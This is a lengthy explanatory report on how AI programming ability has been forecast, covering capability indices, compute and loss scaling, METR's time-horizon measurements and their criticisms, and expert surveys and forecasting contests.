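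The forecast for 2028 may also be too low. A comparison of four OpenAI models scored on both scales suggests that one unit of Ho and colleagues' capability value is worth about 30 points on Anthropic's internal version of the index. The forecast therefore amounts to a gain of 16 or 17 points a year. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, the company's models gained 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5, and 28.8 points a year afterwards if the trend changed at that model. The estimate of the faster rate depends heavily on one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, so that rate may not last.

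Even a correct forecast would be more informative about general ability than about programming. SWE-bench Verified was one of the benchmarks that fitted the scale poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its general capability would suggest, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code. If so, anyone forecasting programming performance would have to predict each company's priorities as well as the general trend.

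*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, the way a thermometer measures temperature. A rise from 1.6 to 2.6 may be a larger or smaller real improvement than one from 2.6 to 3.6. If so, a straight line shows only that the benchmarks fit together conveniently, and a model could reach the forecast 4.4 without anyone knowing what it could do at work.

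### Why compute stopped being a good guide

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's scores from compute because it knew GPT-4's training compute and had trained the small models by the same methods. Outsiders had no such models, and OpenAI published neither GPT-4's training compute nor the fitted values of α and k, so nobody else could apply its formula to the next model.

Training methods also improved. Ho and colleagues estimated by how much, using

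C = k log(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the methods stayed the same while the compute varied. The average was 0.168. They then measured how fast b rose among the best models and got 0.297 a year.

Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total trend of 0.55, and a forecast based only on compute would have left out that share.

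The estimate of how much compute better methods save each year is very uncertain. It is 4-fold based on Llama 2 and 20-fold based on Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Over three years, a 4-fold yearly saving compounds to 64-fold and a 20-fold saving to 8,000-fold, so even someone who knew a future model's compute exactly could badly misjudge its ability.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to a statement by the company's chief architect in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and people outside the company often overestimate the figure.

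PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 2022, so most of these Claude models had at most 40 times as much compute. If methods improved sixfold a year, four years of improvement would multiply the effect of that compute by about 1,300. The sixfold rate is only a central estimate, but even at threefold a year, methods would have contributed more than compute.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see predictive value in compute trends, but they criticize influential compute-based forecasts for having had no independent validation. They recommend systematically comparing such forecasts with what happened.

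### Loss as a substitute for compute

A forecaster who doesn't know a model's compute could use its loss instead, since loss reflects improvements in data and methods during pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies kept their models' losses secret too, until *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported them for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. As in the 2023 prediction, these losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

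Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct next token. That difference is small, but the two models' HumanEval scores differed by 19 points. A model writing a hundred-token program can go wrong at any token, so a slight improvement per token can have a large effect on the chance that the whole program is correct.

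After GPT-4, OpenAI's models became more capable without a matching fall in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, above all the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

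A forecast based only on loss would have missed most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, because the two models had roughly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and an early version of o3 scored 71.7%.

Ranking models by loss could even put them in the wrong order. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it can't be used to predict how much the later stages will add, and from 2024 those stages mattered most for programming.

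*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Part of this speedup could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of code for the test, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. OpenAI's chart also gives dates but not training compute, which Raschka regrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faster improvement came from larger training runs or better methods, which they would need to know to forecast how long it will last.

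## Extrapolating the length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures the tasks a model can finish by how long a skilled person would need for them. This unit is more familiar than a capability value of 2.65 or a loss of 0.91, from which an employer can't tell what work a model can take on. METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The length of task the best models can finish, called their time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to a working day, a week or a month.

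### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Looking up a fact might take a few minutes, while longer tasks include training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. The method has four steps:

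1. METR hires professionals to do the tasks, with the same instructions and tools that the models get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
2. The model, running as an agent, attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
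3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average, and those who do the software tasks have more. An hour on this scale is therefore roughly an hour of work by an experienced mid-level programmer. METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each of those.

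The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. METR fits a and b separately for each model. Every doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by b. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b).

A hypothetical model with a = 4 and b = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours, and an 80% horizon of 2^5.23, or about 38 minutes. For a 17-hour task, four times as long as the 50% horizon, the curve gives a 27% chance of success.

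A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

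*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

### From seconds to hours

METR first estimated that GPT-3 could finish tasks of under ten seconds. The best models of late 2022, when GPT-3.5 was current, could finish tasks of about 30 seconds, according to a summary by AI Directory. METR did not retest GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in January 2026 because their scaffolds would have needed major changes. It did retest GPT-4 and lowered its estimate from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

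| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
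| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | no reliable figure | |

The rows down to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction by METR that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The January revision gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, so horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year. For models released from 2023 onwards, the doubling time is 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161 days), or nearly sevenfold growth a year. For those released from 2024 onwards, it is 88.6 days.

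These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. Before the revision, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for older models fell and most of those for newer ones rose, GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend steeper, although the models were the same. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, but it uses METR's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

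METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by February 2026. In June METR ran Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) said the results were consistent with the existing trend. It also noted that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

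METR released an update with much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

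### From GPT-4 to an eight-hour day

Eight hours is a natural milestone for a programmer, and the arithmetic from GPT-4 is short. Rounding GPT-4's horizon to four minutes:

- Distance: 480 / 4 = 120 times longer, and log2(120) = 6.9 doublings.
- At 196.5 days per doubling: about 1,360 days after 14 March 2023, or the end of November 2026.
- At 130.8 days per doubling: about 900 days, or early September 2025.

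Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model that METR measured above eight hours, in February 2026. The date predicted from the faster rate was about five months too early, and the date from the slower rate was more than nine months too late. Task length grew from four minutes to 12 hours in just under three years, doubling about every 140 days.

The true crossing date is uncertain. Opus 4.6's interval starts well below eight hours, and the interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, extends to about 12 hours. The forecasts also depend on where in GPT-4's interval, 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, they start. Starting from 1.6 minutes instead of four moves the faster forecast to February 2026 and the slower one to August 2027. Starting from 6.9 minutes moves them to May 2025 and June 2026.

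Both rates also benefit from hindsight. The 130.8-day rate comes from models released up to November 2025, after the date it "predicts". METR's method did not exist in March 2023, and the horizons it later assigned to the GPT models would have given very different dates. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, which is three doublings in three and a half months. At that rate, it would have reached eight hours in November 2023. Extrapolating instead from GPT-3, which had a horizon of nearly ten seconds in May 2020, through GPT-4 would have given spring 2027.

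Some people who knew the trend expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon sooner than they did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments, based on a large increase in reinforcement learning, for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of between two and four hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Six months after GPT-5's release, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

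### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher median because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

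Cotra abandoned her earlier forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had since estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take the figure literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she found the raw results persuasive. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

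The 40-hour working week reported in November falls between her two forecasts. It is well above her January median and close to the top of her range, but far below 100 hours. Applying the 130.8-day doubling time to Opus 4.5's five hours gives about 42 hours for the end of 2026, which is closer to 40 than either of her central guesses. The comparison is rough because the November suite contains different tasks and some models may have longer horizons than the ones in the news reports.

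Cotra also expected rapid growth because longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Someone debugging a failing test for an hour can't usefully share the work, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A team can usually finish a month-long project sooner by dividing it, for example by giving the checkout page to one person and the stock records to another. Very few tasks seem to need the same person for a whole year.

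If long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to contribute to a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and written records would replace a shared memory. The time horizon would then rise sharply once it passed a few weeks. Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic some month-long software projects may not be month-long tasks.

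Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Projects benefit when everyone understands the whole, and it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole. A mid-level programmer usually receives work that someone has already divided up, so the argument matters more for forecasts about senior engineers and managers.

### Why the slope is firmer than the horizons

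METR (2026) tested its own calculations in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and found that reasonable alternative assumptions mostly lowered the latest 50% horizons. One problem is that the fitted curve puts the chance of failure on very short tasks near zero, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

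A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR's analyst edited Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have been trained on it. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops below a full working day, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from a few machine learning tasks in which the agent has to make something run faster or score better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the good results are genuine.

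The human times are noisy as well. METR's analysis suggests that four in five individual timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. Most of the lengths at the top of the scale are expert estimates, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

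METR's choice to average only the successful human attempts has the opposite effect, because it ignores people who worked for hours and gave up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task is twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The forecast date for reaching a fixed length, such as eight hours, still moves by one doubling time, or four to six and a half months. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

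Even if the slope is reliable, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves to the data and found that all four fit equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 if growth gradually speeds up. The choice of curve hardly matters for horizons of a working day or week, because the measurements already extend that far.

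Moss also argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR's own alternatives mostly raise the 80% horizons for recent models, so the two analyses differ on both the direction and the size of the error. Until someone reconciles them, the 50% horizons are the safer basis for a forecast.

### The flat stretch near GPT-4's level

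A more fundamental question is whether a task's length measures its difficulty for a model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced that assumption with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·f(log2(t))

All 26 models share the same f, which never falls but can rise faster in some places than in others. A second version of the analysis also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian hid groups of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

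Tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for the models, while difficulty stayed close to METR's straight line for shorter and longer tasks. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

This affects any extrapolation from GPT-4, which sits near the start of the flat stretch. Going from four minutes to eight hours takes 6.9 doublings. The first 2.9, which reach 30 minutes, cover more than 40% of the distance on METR's chart but a much smaller share of the added difficulty. The starting point is also hard to place because a small error in GPT-4's estimated ability produces a large error in minutes. For some models of its era, the new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

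Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on its tasks well, while the labels in minutes are unreliable in the range where GPT-4 falls. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure.

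Difficulty also may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the present range. Among tasks that take a week or a month, it could level off again, in which case horizons would grow quickly, or it could rise sharply, in which case they would stall even as the models kept improving.

### If compute grows more slowly

The trend could also bend because its causes change. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a simple model of how. A system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, and the model then implies

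growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, levelling off slightly for the largest models. Most of these horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks, and the researchers regard the evidence as limited.

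OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Using them moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth in horizon has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The eight-hour milestone came too early for such a slowdown to affect it. Recent growth has also been faster than the seven-month trend behind the 2029 date. From 40 hours in November 2026, two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring the horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. The model also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems did much of that research, horizons could keep growing quickly even while spending slowed.

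### Clean tasks, unfamiliar projects

METR's tasks come with a complete description and a program that marks the result, but a programmer rarely has both for eight hours of ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, so they do not require knowledge of earlier meetings or a large codebase. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day's work for a mid-level programmer who has been on a team for a year.

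METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did poorly on them. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

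For some paid software work, a task's length may not predict its difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the models' success did not correlate with the price of a job. Price should be a decent guide to the hours involved, and METR has no explanation for the result. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly.

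Critics object mainly to what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that those who share it often imply that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. He uses METR's data and a general capability index to extrapolate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. His estimate for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, or 1/133 of that, and his estimate for Google's is about nine minutes.

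The gap is large, but errors in METR's measurements do not explain all of it. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation far beyond the range that METR considered reliable at the time, and it is for 80% success, where the estimates are weakest. The work inside the companies is research, which involves more open-ended decisions than a mid-level programmer's usual tasks. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of research ability, but weaker evidence about routine programming.

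METR accepts much of the criticism. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original study, wrote that many people overstate the precision of the estimates and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026). He had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. He also acknowledged that companies can train on any task a program can grade, so models will tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work.

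Kwa defends the long-run slope. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the estimates of how long humans take should barely change the doubling time. The recent acceleration is less certain, because it depends on long tasks that few people have completed under timed conditions.

All of this evidence concerns reading (b), the length of task a model can finish. By that measure, models reached a programmer's working day at 50% success around February 2026. Few employers would accept a programmer who failed half of their assignments, however, and at 80% success Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour, nearly three doublings short of a working day. If each doubling takes 130.8 days, models would reach a working day at 80% success in early 2027.

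Kwa thinks some programming work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, but METR's January 2026 suite had only 228 tasks in total.

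## Surveys, forecasting contests and their record

Before 2021 there were hardly any measurements of code generation from which to draw a trend line, so the alternative was to ask people for forecasts. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will reach particular milestones, including two that involve writing software. From late 2024, contests and panels asked forecasters to predict exact scores by exact dates, which are easier to mark right or wrong.

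### A sorting program, due in 2026

The older of the two milestones requires a machine to write concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The machine gets only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists.

The first survey, in 2016, was answered by 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Their median answer gave an even chance of reaching the milestone by 2026. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander dates the milestone to 2021, the year of Codex, so the forecast was about five years too late.

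*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 with 296 usable responses. Each person answered questions about only three milestones, and just 11 people gave dates for the Python milestone. Their median forecast was ten years, or 2029, and Codex came out less than two years after they answered.

The third survey, in the summer of 2022, had about 740 respondents. Their median forecast was 2025 for something that Codex had arguably done a year before the survey.

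A question about something machines could already do may simply have confused people. Alexander tested this explanation using five other milestones that his judges decided ChatGPT had reached. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, so those questions did not ask about something machines could already do. The researchers had expected the five milestones to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

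Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. If "hard but not impossible" translates to six years, a person will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Across all 32 milestones, the median forecast moved three years later during the six years between the surveys. That is about halfway between no shift, which a fixed date would produce, and the six-year shift a fixed distance would produce. Forecasts for the Python milestone fit the fixed-distance pattern at first, putting it ten years away in both 2016 and 2019. By 2022 they put it only three years away, so respondents had taken some of the recent progress into account.

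### When did a machine pass?

The size of these errors depends on what counts as passing. Codex could write quicksort, but its training data from GitHub must have contained many copies of it, and the milestone's conditions suggest that the machine should work out the method from a few examples. Another milestone in the 2016 survey, learning to sort long lists without being given the form of the solution, supports this reading. A strict judge could therefore reject 2021 as the date the milestone was met. If the judge settled on 2024 or 2025, the medians from 2016 and 2022 would look very accurate.

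The surveys also used different standards for dating a milestone. In 2016 and 2022 the researchers estimated when it would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, the Python milestone was feasible by mid-2020 at the latest, since OpenAI had Codex working a year later. Zhang and colleagues instead asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make the result public. The date of a public result is easier to verify but comes later, which may account for some of the extra delay in the 2019 forecast.

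### The same question, asked two ways

Half the respondents in these surveys received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed dates and estimated the probability by each date. People with a settled view should give consistent answers in either format.

In 2016 they did so for the Python milestone. The median of 17 people was an even chance in ten years, and the median of 19 others was a 50% chance within ten years. In 2019 the two versions came apart. The 11 people who supplied dates put the even chance ten years away. Another 23 people supplied probabilities, and their medians were:

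- within one year: 8%
- within five years: 40%
- within ten years: 70%

A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% after 6.7 years, or around June 2026, about three years sooner than the other group's answer. Among the 11 people who gave dates, the middle half of answers ranged from 5.5 to 15 years, and one person said 100. The 2029 date usually cited for this survey therefore depends on a few people's answers and on which version they received.

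The difference usually goes the other way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that people who supplied dates expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while people who supplied probabilities expected it in 34. The fixed dates may explain the reversal in 2019. Zhang and colleagues offered 1, 5 and 10 years for the milestones, whereas the 2016 survey offered 10, 20 and 50, and the nearer options may have prompted earlier forecasts.

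Wording had an even larger effect in the same survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the chance that they could do the same for every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. The difference matters for predictions about programmers because some forecasters think of programming as a set of tasks and others as a job.

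Combining the answers adds a little more uncertainty. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every future year, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. For the broadest forecast in the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of method hardly changed the 50% date but had more effect on the very early and very late dates.

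### A website that takes payments

By October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six leading publication venues, the Python milestone was long out of date as a test of programming. A newer milestone was much closer to paid work. It required a machine to build a website that processes payments securely, including the front end and back end, from a set of specifications and without further human help. The combined forecast gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028.

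METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of when models reached this milestone. An experienced programmer could probably build a small shop of this kind in one to three days if an outside company handled the card payments. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and by November the best models had a horizon of about a working week. That would put the milestone in 2026, or in 2025 if "feasible" includes the year that a laboratory could spend on it, which would make the researchers' forecast two or three years too late.

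But the description leaves a lot open. Building "from scratch" could mean writing the payment system itself, a far larger project than connecting to an existing one. It is also much harder to establish that nobody can steal the customers' card details than to check that a test payment goes through, which anyone can do. And a programmer would normally question some of the specifications along the way, but the ban on further human input rules this out.

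The researchers answered seven months after GPT-4's release. They expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey had. Their forecasts for specific milestones changed much less: across the 32 milestones in both surveys, the average date came forward by one year, and 11 of the dates moved later.

The researchers also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Computing and mathematical jobs received 91 answers, more than any other category. Because this broad category includes researchers like themselves, the answers do not show what they expected for ordinary programmers specifically. Still, few of these respondents seem to have expected their own kind of work to be automated early.

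Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes another survey, from December 2024, in which over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October 2023 the corresponding forecast had been 27 years away, so after a year of progress researchers expected, if anything, a slightly longer wait. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers underestimated the pace of progress in both mathematics and programming, two fields where a machine can check the answers.

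### Metaculus and its programming test

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make predictions and earn points for accuracy. It gives more weight to forecasters with good records. One of its most popular questions is when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a system must answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set, hold a conversation without being recognised as a machine, and explain its choices.

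Metaculus's programming criterion requires a system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each. Few forecasts from the period defined programming ability this precisely. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 55.0% of these problems using CodeChain, which let it revise its answers. This was 35 percentage points below the threshold.

Metaculus's date for general AI can't be read as a date for programming, because even if a model solved every APPS problem, the question would stay open until some system could also build the Lego set. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software but slow progress in robotics would give a late date, as would one who expects slow progress in both.

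Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. The site beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, so its AI forecasts were useful, but less so than its forecasts in general. The AI questions may have been harder, or the users may have known less about the subject.

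### The AI 2025 survey

The website AI Digest asked for predictions that it could score within a year. Its survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Participants predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as company revenue and several other indicators.

Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. In the survey of researchers a year earlier, the forecast was an even chance by 2047.

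Forecasters mostly predicted the benchmarks well. RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to difficult programming work, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 1 matches a reference result from human experts. The best score at the start was 0.61. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13, although the winning model attempted only five of the seven problems.

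The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Respondents had reasonably argued that the tasks suit reasoning models, that companies were working hard to improve their scores, and that scores tend to rise quickly toward the maximum once models solve more than half the problems. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with all three arguments and was slightly puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%.

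Epoch AI's records may provide part of the answer. All the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the tasks, so a single model would have had to outperform all of them combined to reach 88%. Respondents couldn't have known that figure at the start of the year, but it shows that the forecast left little room for faulty tasks.

Forecasters instead guessed too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests. They expected a best score of 62%, and the actual best was 82%. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of making their models look dangerous. Others called the benchmark hard and did not extend its existing trend.

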